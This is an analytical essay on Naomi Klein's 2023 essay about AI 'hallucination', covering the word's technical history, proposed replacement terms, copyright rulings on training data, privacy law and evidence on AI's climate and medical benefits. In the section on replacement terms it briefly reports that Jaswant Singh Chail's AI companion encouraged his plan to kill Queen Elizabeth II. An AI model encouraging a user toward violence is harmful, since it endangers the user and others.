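# Naomi Klein's essay "AI machines aren't 'hallucinating'. But their makers are"

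## What did the essay argue, and is "hallucination" the wrong word?

"AI machines aren't 'hallucinating'. But their makers are" is an essay by the Canadian writer Naomi Klein, published in The Guardian on 8 May 2023. It is about generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other media after training on large collections of human work. Klein argued that the people selling these systems were promising benefits without good grounds, and that these promises helped to hide the taking of other people's work and data.

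Klein had been a prominent critic of corporate power for more than two decades when the essay appeared. Her book *No Logo* is about brands and the labour behind them, *The Shock Doctrine* is about governments and companies that use disasters to push through free-market policies, and *This Changes Everything* is about capitalism and the climate. According to *Klein on the climate crisis and AIs role* (2023), a blog post published the same month as the essay, she was professor of climate justice at the University of British Columbia and co-director of its Centre for Climate Justice.

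OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a little over five months before Klein's essay appeared. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a generative AI system trained on text. Its users soon came across invented court cases, academic papers and biographies, written in the same confident prose as the correct answers. Such false or invented statements are usually called hallucinations, the term Klein's title refers to. The account of the essay below relies on people who summarised and quoted it, most fully Cynthia Murrell (2023) in *AI Builders and the Illusions they Promote*.

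### The argument

Klein asked why the industry did not call these mistakes "algorithmic junk" or "glitches". Her answer, as Alberto Romero (2023) reported it in *AI's Greatest Lie*, was that "hallucination" lets AI's promoters admit that their machines go wrong while still suggesting that the machines have minds, because the word comes from human psychology. That suggestion feeds the belief that the industry is well on its way to building minds like ours. Klein wrote that the chief executives and their admirers were the ones having "wild hallucinations". In her sense, a hallucination is a promise about AI's benefits that, in her view, lacks evidence.

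She attacked four such promises. One was that AI would solve the climate crisis. Klein thought it more likely to make the crisis worse. She also disputed the view, which she attributed to Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, that the failure to deal with climate change came from a shortage of intelligence. *Links #3* (2023), a blogger's reading list from four weeks later, includes her reply that highly qualified people had been telling governments for decades to cut emissions, leave carbon in the ground and tackle the overconsumption of the rich, and that governments had not taken the advice.

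The promise that AI would help politicians and officials make wiser choices rests on a similar assumption, that they want to serve the public good and only lack insight. Klein's figures suggest that lobbying also influences them. The top technology companies had spent a record $70 million lobbying Washington in the previous year, more than the oil and gas industry.

Klein also rejected the claim that the public could trust the technology giants not to break the world. According to Murrell, she cited Google's book-scanning project, Uber's undermining of the taxi trade and Facebook's mishandling of user data, all cases in which a company moved first and regulators gave in.

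The last promise was that AI would take over boring work and free people to follow their passions. Klein allowed that this might come true in a society like the one in *Star Trek*, but argued that in the existing one, people who lose their jobs to software have no safety net.

Klein offered one hypothesis for why companies make these promises, which is that they are cover stories for "the largest and most consequential theft in human history". She wrote that the richest companies in the world were seizing all the human knowledge they could collect in digital form and walling it off inside their own products. Many of those products would then compete with the people whose work had trained them. Her example was a living painter or photographer whose pictures go into an image generator, which can then imitate that artist's work while the money goes to others. The general word for this is dispossession,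 which means taking what people made or held in common and turning it into private property or profit. Klein thought it should be illegal, and the courts have since considered at length whether it is.

According to Murrell's summary, Klein thought AI could help to end poverty, eliminate disease and reverse climate change in a society organised around people's welfare and the preservation of the planet. But she argued that the present system exists to extract wealth, and she expected AI to become a "fearsome tool of further dispossession and despoilation" under it.

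### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Klein's essay raises three separate claims, each needing its own evidence, though it can be read as making a single charge, roughly that AI is all hype. The first claim, about capability, is that AI cannot deliver the benefits. The second, about ownership, is that AI could deliver them, but won't as long as the present companies own it and the present economy surrounds it. The third, about motive, is that the promises serve the people who make them.

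Klein does not need the capability claim, which is hard to reconcile with her concession about a better-ordered society. Her worry about jobs requires AI to be fairly capable, since a translator loses work to a machine only if it translates well enough for clients to stop paying the translator. Listing what AI systems can now do therefore responds to her title but misses most of her argument. Readers can easily make this mistake because of the title, since a hallucination is ordinarily a perception of something that isn't there at all.

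Klein's argument depends mostly on her claim about ownership, which she makes in a stronger and a weaker form. On climate, she argues that the benefit will not arrive, because the obstacle is political and more intelligence does nothing to remove it. On drudgery, she argues that the benefit may well arrive but go to somebody else. The climate version is easier to attack. If AI helps to design a battery that makes clean power cheaper than coal, a government needs less courage to close its coal plants, and intelligence has supplied part of what Klein says only politics can supply. Klein already points out that every energy source does some ecological harm, so cheap clean power would still leave the overconsumption of the rich to deal with. Her reply narrows the disagreement, but how much of the climate problem comes from a lack of good technology, and how much from a refusal to use what exists,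 is an empirical question that the nature of capitalism does not settle.

Private ownership also doesn't settle whether a technology will benefit the public. Drug companies answer to their shareholders, yet they have sold medicines that saved millions of lives. Klein could reply that patents and prices kept some of those medicines from people who needed them, which is true. But that means the outcome depends on the product, its price and the rules around it, so each promise about AI has to be judged separately.

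The claim about motive is the most quotable of the three but adds the least to the argument. A self-serving motive weakens a promise as evidence without making it false. A drug company profits from announcing that its new drug works, and sometimes the drug does work, which a trial can establish. If a company would make the same promise whether or not it were true, then P(promise | true) and P(promise | false) are nearly equal, and hearing the promise should barely change a listener's opinion. That is a reason to ignore the chief executives and look for better evidence, but not to conclude that their promises are false.

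Klein's two images are also somewhat at odds. People who hallucinate believe in what they see, whereas people with a cover story usually know that it is one. The images are still compatible, because a sincere belief can hide a theft as well as a lie can, and Klein presented the cover story as a hypothesis. It remains a real question whether the makers are deluded or dishonest, but her argument about ownership doesn't depend on the answer.

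### Who chose the word?

The most careful response to Klein's opening point came a year later from a sympathiser, Joshua Pearson, who teaches courses in science fiction and media in the California State University system. In *Why "Hallucination"?* (2024), an article for the Los Angeles Review of Books, he called her essay excellent and found it so satisfying that he suspected himself of confirmation bias. But he objected that Klein, like most left-wing critics of the word "hallucination", assumed an origin story that has the form of a conspiracy theory, in which the technology's developers must have adopted the word because it is useful for mystifying the public. He went back to the early technical papers to check.

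The oldest use he discusses dates from 1982, when John Tait, in a report on automatic summarising, described a fault in a text-reading program named FRUMP. The program had built-in expectations about what a story would contain, and would find a match for them regardless of what the text said. Tait called this the "hallucination of matches", and was most bothered that the program gave no sign of difficulty. In 1985 Eric Mjolsness used the word for something deliberate. To clean up images of fingerprints, he first built a network that produced tidy fingerprint-like patterns out of random input, and this stage was the hallucination. The next step was to adjust the network so that a real, smudged print would yield a clean pattern close to it. Around 2000 Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade enlarged blurry pictures of faces by a related method and described the added pixels as hallucinated. Maleki, Padmanabhan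 and Dutta (2024) observe in *AI Hallucinations* that image researchers at that time regarded hallucination as an asset.

Language researchers adopted the word as a name for a fault. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace its changing meaning in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. In machine translation, it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. In summarising, it meant anything the source document did not support, even if it happened to be true. It later came to mean false statements in general. By February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT was released, there was enough of this work for Ji and colleagues (2022) to survey it in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, where they also defended the term. They argued that a hallucination in psychology is an unreal perception that feels real, and that a fluent but unfaithful text is similarly hard to tell from a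 sound one.

So promoters of chatbots did not coin the word. Pearson also rejects an account of its origin that would have implicated AI companies more. Ben Zimmer of The Wall Street Journal had traced the word to a 2015 blog post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and a 2018 paper by researchers working with Google, but both appeared decades too late to be the origin.

It is less clear that this refutes Klein. In the sentence Pearson quotes, she was describing the term's adoption, writing that the architects and boosters of generative AI had "settled on" it. The term's spread does need some explanation. Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases for papers from 2013 to October 2023 and found 333 that defined AI hallucination among 3,753 records. They saw hardly any definitions outside computer science before ChatGPT's release. Afterwards the word was widely used, but with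 so little agreement on its meaning that some definitions contradicted each other.

The most mundane explanation is that "hallucination" was already a technical term when the subject became famous. That explains why the word was available, but not why it beat its rivals. The best evidence on that question is OpenAI's own *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which came out two months before Klein's essay. OpenAI gave hallucinations their own section and added in a footnote that the framing may suggest the model has human traits, and so give people a wrong idea of how it learns. The company knew of the objection and kept the word. But a company that wanted the word for its glamour would be unlikely to have attached a warning to it, or to have written in the same section that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models improve, because users come to trust the models. To support her point,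 Klein would need evidence that companies preferred the word because it flattered their products. Pearson's history supplies none, and the footnote seems to reflect a habit of following common usage as much as cunning.

Researchers have kept the word but removed most of its psychological meaning. Liu and colleagues, in a paper revised in June 2026, give the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When someone asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A specialist in summarising would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but a specialist in answering general questions would call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose stating in advance which reference world counts (a document, a database, the real world) and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output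 then contains a hallucination if at least one checkable claim in it is false by that standard. Claims that nobody can yet check count as unknown.

By this definition, a promise that AI will one day cure diseases is not a hallucination when someone makes it, because its truth is unknown. Klein's usage is closer to what summarisation researchers call an extrinsic hallucination, a statement that cannot be verified from the source but may turn out to be true.

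### The proposed replacements

A month before Klein, the biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu (2023), in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting*, made the basic objection that to hallucinate is to have a false perception, and a language model perceives nothing. Maleki and colleagues report that psychiatrists also object to the metaphor, because it ties a machine's defects to schizophrenia and adds to the stigma of the illness. United Nations University's *Concern around saying AI hallucinates* comes closest to Klein's view, arguing that the word shifts blame from the company to the software.

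There is a little evidence that such framing has effects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Petersen and Almor in which describing AI systems as agents or as instruments changed how people divided responsibility for harm between the system and its creators. It also cites a study in which people who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT were more likely to take its advice, though the study found no such link for attributing consciousness to it. Both findings concern humanlike framing in general, so they make Klein's suspicion only somewhat more plausible.

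Klein's alternative, "glitch", is not much better than "hallucination". A glitch is a malfunction, and Bergstrom and Ogbunu point out that ChatGPT is not malfunctioning when it gives the population of Mars as 2.5 billion. It generates plausible text, and the same process produces both true and false sentences. "Glitch" therefore still gives the flattering impression that the machine normally reports reality and occasionally slips, while "algorithmic junk" at least avoids this.

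"Confabulation" has had more official success. In medicine it means unknowingly filling a gap in memory with a false recollection. According to *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), the AI critic Gary Marcus pressed for the term, though the paper itself uses "hallucination". NIST, the US standards agency, uses "confabulation" in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), with a footnote on the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" make AI sound human. That complaint also applies to "confabulation", since human patients confabulate too. In *Just noise in the neurons* (2025), Chris von Csefalvay judged the term just as bad and suggested saying that the model is wrong.

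Bergstrom and Ogbunu prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. Slater, Humphries and Hicks agree in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, and add that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when its output is true. Not caring seems to require a mind, but Bergstrom and Ogbunu answer that the intent can belong to the designers, who built a system to impress people without taking enough care to make it accurate. This would fit Klein's argument, since it puts the fault with the makers. But Lucy Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, notes that Gunkel and Coghlan find "bullshit" as anthropomorphic as the words it is meant to replace, and think "hallucination" and "confabulation" are better metaphors.

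Anna Mills and Nate Angell proposed "mirage", which places the illusion in the reader's perception rather than in the machine. On a podcast from information labs, Angell also defended having a separate word for wrong outputs. This is a practical objection to "bullshit" and to Pearson's wish to revive the older image-processing sense of "hallucination", which covers everything the system produces. A word for all of a chatbot's output may describe the mechanism well, but a lawyer checking citations still needs a word for the ones that do not exist.

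Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit", even as metaphors, because they think the human mind is the wrong source of comparisons. Osler is more relaxed and expects different metaphors to bring out different things. She focuses on people who come to hallucinate together with a chatbot, such as Jaswant Singh Chail, whose AI companion encouraged his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Like Klein, she attributes the hallucination to people instead of the machine, but to chatbot users rather than makers.

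Klein is right that "hallucination" misleads. For everyday purposes, "error" or "false statement" would do, without the psychiatric connotations. But very little else in her essay depends on the word. Her objections to the four promises would be just as strong if the industry had said "error" from the start.

### First readers

The bloggers who shared the essay in its first weeks mostly agreed with it. Murrell endorsed the charge of theft outright. Curtis McHale, in *Tech CEOs are hallucinating* (2023), accepted that AI's proponents were the ones hallucinating, and complained that most new technology arrives without an explanation of its concrete benefit.

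Romero, who writes a newsletter on AI, responded within the week. He agreed with Klein about the word "hallucination" and admitted that he had carelessly used such humanlike terms himself. He also criticized the name of the whole field, writing that "artificial intelligence" is probably the least accurate name it could have and that the name succeeded because it is inaccurate. He praised Klein's political analysis but declined to debate it, leaving readers to decide whether AI would end in dispossession.

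## Was training AI on people's work and data a theft?

Klein accused AI companies of taking the digital record of human knowledge and creativity without consent and enclosing it in products they own. She still holds this view. On 30 July 2026 the news programme Democracy Now! read out a viral quotation in which she supposedly accused the industry of theft, then learned that the text was AI-generated. In Democracy Now!'s *Digital Doppelgangers* (2026), Klein disowned the words but added that she had "said things very similar".

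Taking people's work can be wrong even when it is legal. Courts decide only whether it is legal, and their answer depends partly on what happens to a book during training.

### How a model uses a book

In August 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) gives one of the clearest public accounts of how books are copied to train AI. Engineers copied each chosen book from the company's digital library into a training set. They made a second copy by removing headers, page numbers and other low-value text. Software then converted the text into tokens, short sequences of characters that each have a number, and copied this version repeatedly during training.

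The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token. During training, software compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next. If the model gave that token a probability of p, the error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. The software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. A single book usually changes the weights only a tiny amount, and its changes are mixed with those from millions of other texts.

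But models also memorise text, especially text that occurs many times in the training data, because memorising a passage is the surest way to predict it. The three authors said Anthropic's models had stored their books almost word for word, and Alsup accepted this for the sake of argument. According to one exhibit, the models memorised "A LOT, like A LOT". Anthropic had put filters between the model and the public, however, and the authors did not allege that any user had received a copy of their text.

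### What the courts have decided

US law allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission, under a rule called fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. A use is much more likely to qualify if it is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose and does not simply substitute for the original.

Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025 that training Claude was fair use, and called it "spectacularly" transformative. He reasoned that people have always read books, remembered them and drawn on them in their own writing, and that nobody could make them pay each time. He assumed that Claude would cause an explosion of competing works, but said the authors who sued had no more of a legal complaint about that than if schools taught children to write well. He also said they had no right to the money that a market in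 training licences might bring.

Alsup ruled separately on Anthropic's library. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and meant to keep them forever, including books it had decided not to train on. He found that this was not fair use. He wrote that Anthropic could have bought books but "preferred to steal them", and that buying a copy later would not absolve it of "liability for the theft".

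He ordered a trial on the pirated copies. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, or about $72 billion for the roughly 482,000 books eventually covered. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported that another judge approved the deal on 20 July 2026, by which time authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books. According to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement site, the first payments, of about 70% of each award, were scheduled for the week of 23 November.

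The money compensates authors for the piracy, not for the training. After it stopped using pirate sites, Anthropic bought millions of printed books, many of them used, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Alsup held that this was lawful. Authors earn nothing from second-hand sales, so if Anthropic had bought every book used and never used a pirate site, it would have owed these authors nothing under his ruling, and they would have faced the same competition from Claude.

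In 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that the Google book-scanning project Klein criticized was fair use, and Alsup relied on that decision. Anthropic had hired the project's former head of partnerships to obtain "all the books in the world".

Two days after Alsup, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court also ruled for an AI company, but his reasoning was much closer to Klein's. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), Chhabria found the use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, but the record contained no evidence of any. He rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren because one person with a language model can produce countless competing works in a fraction of the time. He thought this flooding of the market, which lawyers call market dilution, would make unlicensed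 training illegal in many cases, but that these authors had lost because they made the wrong arguments.

Meta downloaded the books through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system whose users also upload to each other, and the authors' claim that Meta thereby distributed pirated books is still pending. Meta argues that any uploading was part of a fair use, according to Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*. MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026) reported that the authors asked in June 2026 for permission to appeal the ruling on training. Chhabria has scheduled the trial in a related case, brought by the publisher Entrepreneur Media, for 3 May 2027. PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026) describes it as the first trial over Meta's book piracy.

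The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers are now part of the litigation. Together they claim rights to 10.8 million works. They were still waiting for a ruling on fair use in early November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The US government sided with OpenAI, telling the judge that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, backed neither party. It argued that training ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. The distinction matters to news sites because they lose a visit each time a chatbot relays today's article.

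The only federal appeals court to rule on AI training so far decided against the AI company. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write short summaries of legal points, called headnotes. A start-up named Ross used thousands of them, through a contractor, to train a rival search tool. The tool showed users passages from court opinions but no headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for a three-judge panel in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, nevertheless held that this was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

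So copying is not always fair use just because customers never see the copied text, a fact to which Alsup gave a lot of weight. Commentators disagree about how far the ruling extends. Ross's system was not generative, and the decision does not bind courts in California or New York. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) argues for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, that the ruling should worry companies sued over generative AI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

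In November 2025, two European courts ruled on whether a trained AI model contains copies of the works it was trained on. A Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI. It held that the model contained reproductions of song lyrics that ChatGPT could recite, and that Europe's exception for text and data mining did not cover them. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court in London held that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store the pictures. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training itself for lack of evidence that it took place in Britain.

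A federal judge's ruling therefore supports Klein's word "theft", but only for the downloading of pirated books. Both California rulings on generative AI reject the broader claim that training without consent is illegal in itself, though Chhabria's leaves open the possibility that authors could win with better evidence. Neither case concerned pictures, so the rulings don't settle Klein's example of the living painter. No fair-use ruling can settle her complaint about enclosure, because copyright law doesn't address who ought to own a model.

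### Was it wrong even where it was legal?

The facts in the Anthropic case make the moral charge harder to dismiss. AI companies often say that asking everyone for permission would be impractical, which is plausible for the open web but much less so for books. According to the district court's order, Anthropic sent an email or two to major publishers about licences and then let the conversations lapse, while another large technology company soon reached a deal with a major publisher. Judge Alsup also accepted that Anthropic valued these books for their good writing, and could have done without them by spending more on staff writers, for example.

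Using someone's work without their consent, using it without paying them, and competing with them are each ordinary. A critic quotes a novel without asking, a reader borrows it for free, and another novelist competes for the same readers. AI training is unusual because it does all three to the same person, using their work without consent or payment to build a product that competes with them.

The usual reply is that learning from published work does not take it from the author, who still has the work and owns the copyright. Copyright has never covered facts, ideas or general style, and novelists have always learned from other novelists without paying them. This is a good argument against the word "theft", but a weaker one against "dispossession", because people can lose their livelihoods while still owning their work.

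The comparison with human learning also assumes that people are free to learn from others' work because of what learning is. Another possible reason is that this freedom has been harmless to authors, since people learn slowly and each can write only so much. The second explanation seems better, because copyright exists to encourage people to create. If it is right, the answer depends on how much income writers and artists lose and whether they produce less as a result. Judge Alsup assumed there would be a flood of competing works but considered it irrelevant. Judge Chhabria thought such a flood could be decisive but had no evidence of it, so neither judge measured the loss.

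Klein's charge also conflates two wrongs with different remedies. If companies took the property of individual authors, they should pay those authors. If they took a commons, the shared knowledge of humanity, no author has a special right to payment, and the remedy would be something like public ownership, a tax or models that anyone can use. "Walling it off" is somewhat misleading in either case, since the books and websites remain as available as before. Some companies do restrict access to their models, but Meta let other people download the weights of Llama, the model in Chhabria's case.

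### Would more copyright help artists?

Some people who share Klein's distrust of large companies think copyright is the wrong remedy. The writer Cory Doctorow compares giving creative workers more copyright to giving a bullied child more lunch money. A few publishers, record labels and studios control access to the audience, so they can require creative workers to sign over any new right as a condition of the contract. A right to license AI training would mostly end up with those companies. It might also protect the biggest AI companies from competition, because they can afford licences that a university or a start-up cannot.

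The litigation gives this argument some support. Thomson Reuters, which won the only appeal, is a large corporation. Not all writers want the protection that publishers seek on their behalf. In the Times case, OpenAI quoted briefs from groups including Authors Alliance and library associations, and from a few individual writers.

However, the Anthropic settlement made money available to authors. If several people hold rights in a book, they have to agree on how to split the money, and a court-appointed official can resolve disputes. Doctorow's objection is about bargaining power, and a right with fair terms attached could still help. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike six days before Klein's essay appeared, and their contract that autumn limited how studios could use AI, without any change to copyright law.

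### Personal data

Copyright protects the person who wrote a text, not someone whose address, illness or arrest appears in it. A copyright victory for The New York Times would not help the people its articles are about. They usually want to control information about themselves rather than be paid for it, which is a matter for privacy law.

The European Union's data protection law, among the strictest, requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, but consent is only one of six. AI developers tend to rely on another, "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their purpose against the rights of the people concerned. Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, five weeks before Klein's essay, partly because it saw no legal basis for the training. It let the service return about a month later, after OpenAI had given people more information and a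 way to object. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, noting that users could opt out.

Klein is right that companies used people's data without asking, but even in Europe that does not automatically make it illegal. An opt-out is a weak substitute for consent because it only helps people who hear about it before their data is used for training. Removing one person's data from a trained model is difficult.

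AI can also imitate a person, which is a further problem and one Klein has experienced. She told Democracy Now! that a fake quotation attributed to her mixed and matched things she really had said, that photographs were treated the same way, and that she at first thought the quotation was hers. When she searched for "theft tech", a term of her co-author Astra Taylor's that she knew she had quoted, Google's Gemini directed her to other AI-generated material as the source of the false quotation. Copyright offers little help against a fake that copies a manner of speaking instead of particular sentences. Klein wants the law to force companies to label AI-generated work.

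## How have the promised benefits turned out?

Klein's main claim is about ownership, so evidence that AI works addresses only part of her argument. Evidence about who gains is harder to find because researchers measure accuracy and speed far more often.

### Climate

Others share Klein's view that climate change is a political problem that more intelligence would not solve. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that renewables are already cheaper than fossil fuels, and attributes the delay to vested interests, misinformation and economic structures. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) adds that a perfectly helpful AI information system could only tell people what they already know.

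This is a good argument against AI as an adviser, but a weaker one against AI as a tool. Software that spots a methane leak in satellite images gives the operator new information, and software that adjusts heating can save around 10% of a building's energy without any new law. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimated in *AI and climate change* (April 2025) that such uses could save 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, about four times the emissions it expected from data centres. It counted only existing applications, not breakthroughs. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated": IEA report* (2025) quotes the agency's estimate that broad use of existing AI tools could save around 5% of energy-related emissions.

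But the IEA warned that there was "no momentum" to ensure wide adoption of these tools, and that some savings could disappear, for example if self-driving cars drew people away from public transport. When it later surveyed energy companies, they named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier. So Klein is right that a lack of intelligence is not the main obstacle. But training staff and sharing data are much easier than overcoming the political resistance she has in mind.

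Data centres also use less electricity than the public argument suggests, though their use is growing fast. They used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's April 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.7% of the world total of 28,600 terawatt-hours given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The agency expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of the total, and their emissions to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but making a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than producing a simple text answer.

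These figures leave out AI's effect on the rest of the economy. If AI makes people richer, they will buy more things that take energy to produce. The IEA estimates that this could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, while well-documented uses of AI could save about 3% of final energy consumption. The two effects might roughly cancel out.

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a standard model of how economic growth, emissions and climate damage affect each other. In the model, with weak climate policy, AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 if it is about as important as earlier information technology, and 0.8°C if it is on the scale of a new industrial revolution. To offset its own emissions, AI would have to cut the carbon emitted per unit of output by about 28% in the first case and 90% in the second.

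The size of these effects depends on a pessimistic baseline, in which annual emissions reach 61.8 billion tonnes in 2100 even without AI. The policy results are more useful for judging Klein's argument. Under weak policy, climate costs cancelled a fifth to a quarter of AI's economic gains, but under the best carbon tax they cancelled less than 4%. This supports Klein's view that politics matters more than the technology. However, the modelled tax operates within a market economy, a much smaller change than she wants.

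The economist Nicholas Stern is among the most prominent people to argue that AI will help cut emissions. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) examines its possible uses in power, food and transport. According to LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually*, the study estimates that these could save 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, more than data centres would add. That is two to four times the IEA's figure of 1.4 billion tonnes, probably in part because it includes food. Both figures assume that people will use AI effectively, which Klein could doubt even if she accepted Stern's numbers.

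Hopes for AI may also delay climate action. Schütze (2024), in *The impacts of AI futurism*, accepts that AI can help with climate problems, but argues that faith in technology makes the crisis seem less urgent and so protects business as usual. One of Schütze's examples is a former OpenAI manager who thought ChatGPT's answers on removing carbon dioxide from the air were already quite good. The paper is theoretical, though, and doesn't measure whether any government or company delayed action because of AI.

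Klein's argument had changed by February 2026. In *Climate*, an interview for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, Klein (2026) described a "three-legged stool" of technology companies, fossil fuel companies and the state. She said fossil fuel companies were panicking because solar power had become cheaper than gas, and data centres gave them a new market. The state, including the police and the military, buys the technology. Donald Trump could repeal climate rules, she said, but only AI could create new customers for gas. As an example of a company choosing AI over the climate, she cited Elon Musk's, which powers its chatbot Grok with methane.

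The IEA provides some support for this. American developers who face long waits for a grid connection are planning gas plants beside their data centres. Worldwide, data centres may have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas capacity by 2030. But the agency also studied share prices and found no general benefit to energy companies, because AI's demand is too small compared with the whole energy sector. The clearest winners were makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment, along with some nuclear companies and energy start-ups. AI has therefore helped part of the gas business, but "lifeline" overstates its effect on fossil fuels as a whole.

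Klein also said that the world cannot both leave fossil fuels and build all these data centres, because even green technology has a cost. This looks exaggerated at the global level. Data centres are expected to add 465 terawatt-hours of demand in the five years to 2030, less than a quarter of what the IEA expects all users to add in the two years to 2027. The conflict is more serious locally, where data centres compete with other users for grid connections and can raise electricity prices if supply is tight. Governments and regulators decide whether technology companies or households pay for the new power lines, so policy directly affects who gains, which is the question Klein raised.

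Recent climate policy fits Klein's account of politics fairly well. *IEA* (Evans, 2026), a Carbon Brief article on the International Energy Agency's latest World Energy Outlook, reported that the UN climate talks in Antalya failed to adopt a goal for electrification. Many governments were pursuing electrification anyway, because the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz had made imported oil and gas look risky to rely on. Their interests had changed without any change in their knowledge of the climate. Global carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025, but the world is still on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century.

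Klein sees good uses for AI, including medical research, more efficient renewables and the revival of endangered languages. But she thinks they depend less on enormous data centres than on smaller, carefully curated datasets and public research that governments are cutting. She places her hopes in local opposition to the data centres, a struggle she called the most unifying she had ever seen.

### Medicine and science

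Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the boldest medical promise when he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in 2025 that AI might end disease within a decade or so. The best evidence so far concerns much smaller goals.

In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group without AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, and a single radiologist read most of the low-risk ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Earlier results from the same trial showed that radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

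Finding more cancers is not always good for patients, because some of those cancers would never have harmed them. A better sign would be a fall in cancers that turn up between screenings, because these cancers are often aggressive. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference may be due to chance. Screening does not cure cancer, and the trial did not measure deaths.

Sweden's use of AI in screening also helps test Klein's claim about ownership. A private company sells the software, but the public health service runs the screening, so women get better detection and the service saves radiologists' time. A for-profit clinic using the same software might keep the savings. Some countries already have institutions that share the benefits, which suggests that AI can serve the public without the complete reorganisation of society that Klein has in mind.

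AI has also helped to create a drug, though nobody yet knows how well it works. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a molecule that targets it, now called rentosertib. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. The high-dose group had only 18 patients, so the result justified little more than a larger trial. The company announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) that this Phase 3 trial had begun on 9 September. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. The drug would then treat a single disease, and its price would determine how many patients benefited.

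Weather forecasting has made more progress. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, though human forecasters still make the final decisions. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model is on average as accurate three days ahead as earlier models were two days ahead. The extra day gives people more time to evacuate, but that helps only if their government has somewhere for them to go.

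None of these three systems is a chatbot, and each learned from specialised data, which fits Klein's preference for smaller, curated systems. But Google, which built the hurricane model, is also in the "arms race" she condemns. The same company can pay for both kinds of research, so stopping the large projects might also harm the small ones. Large general-purpose models have also become useful to scientists.

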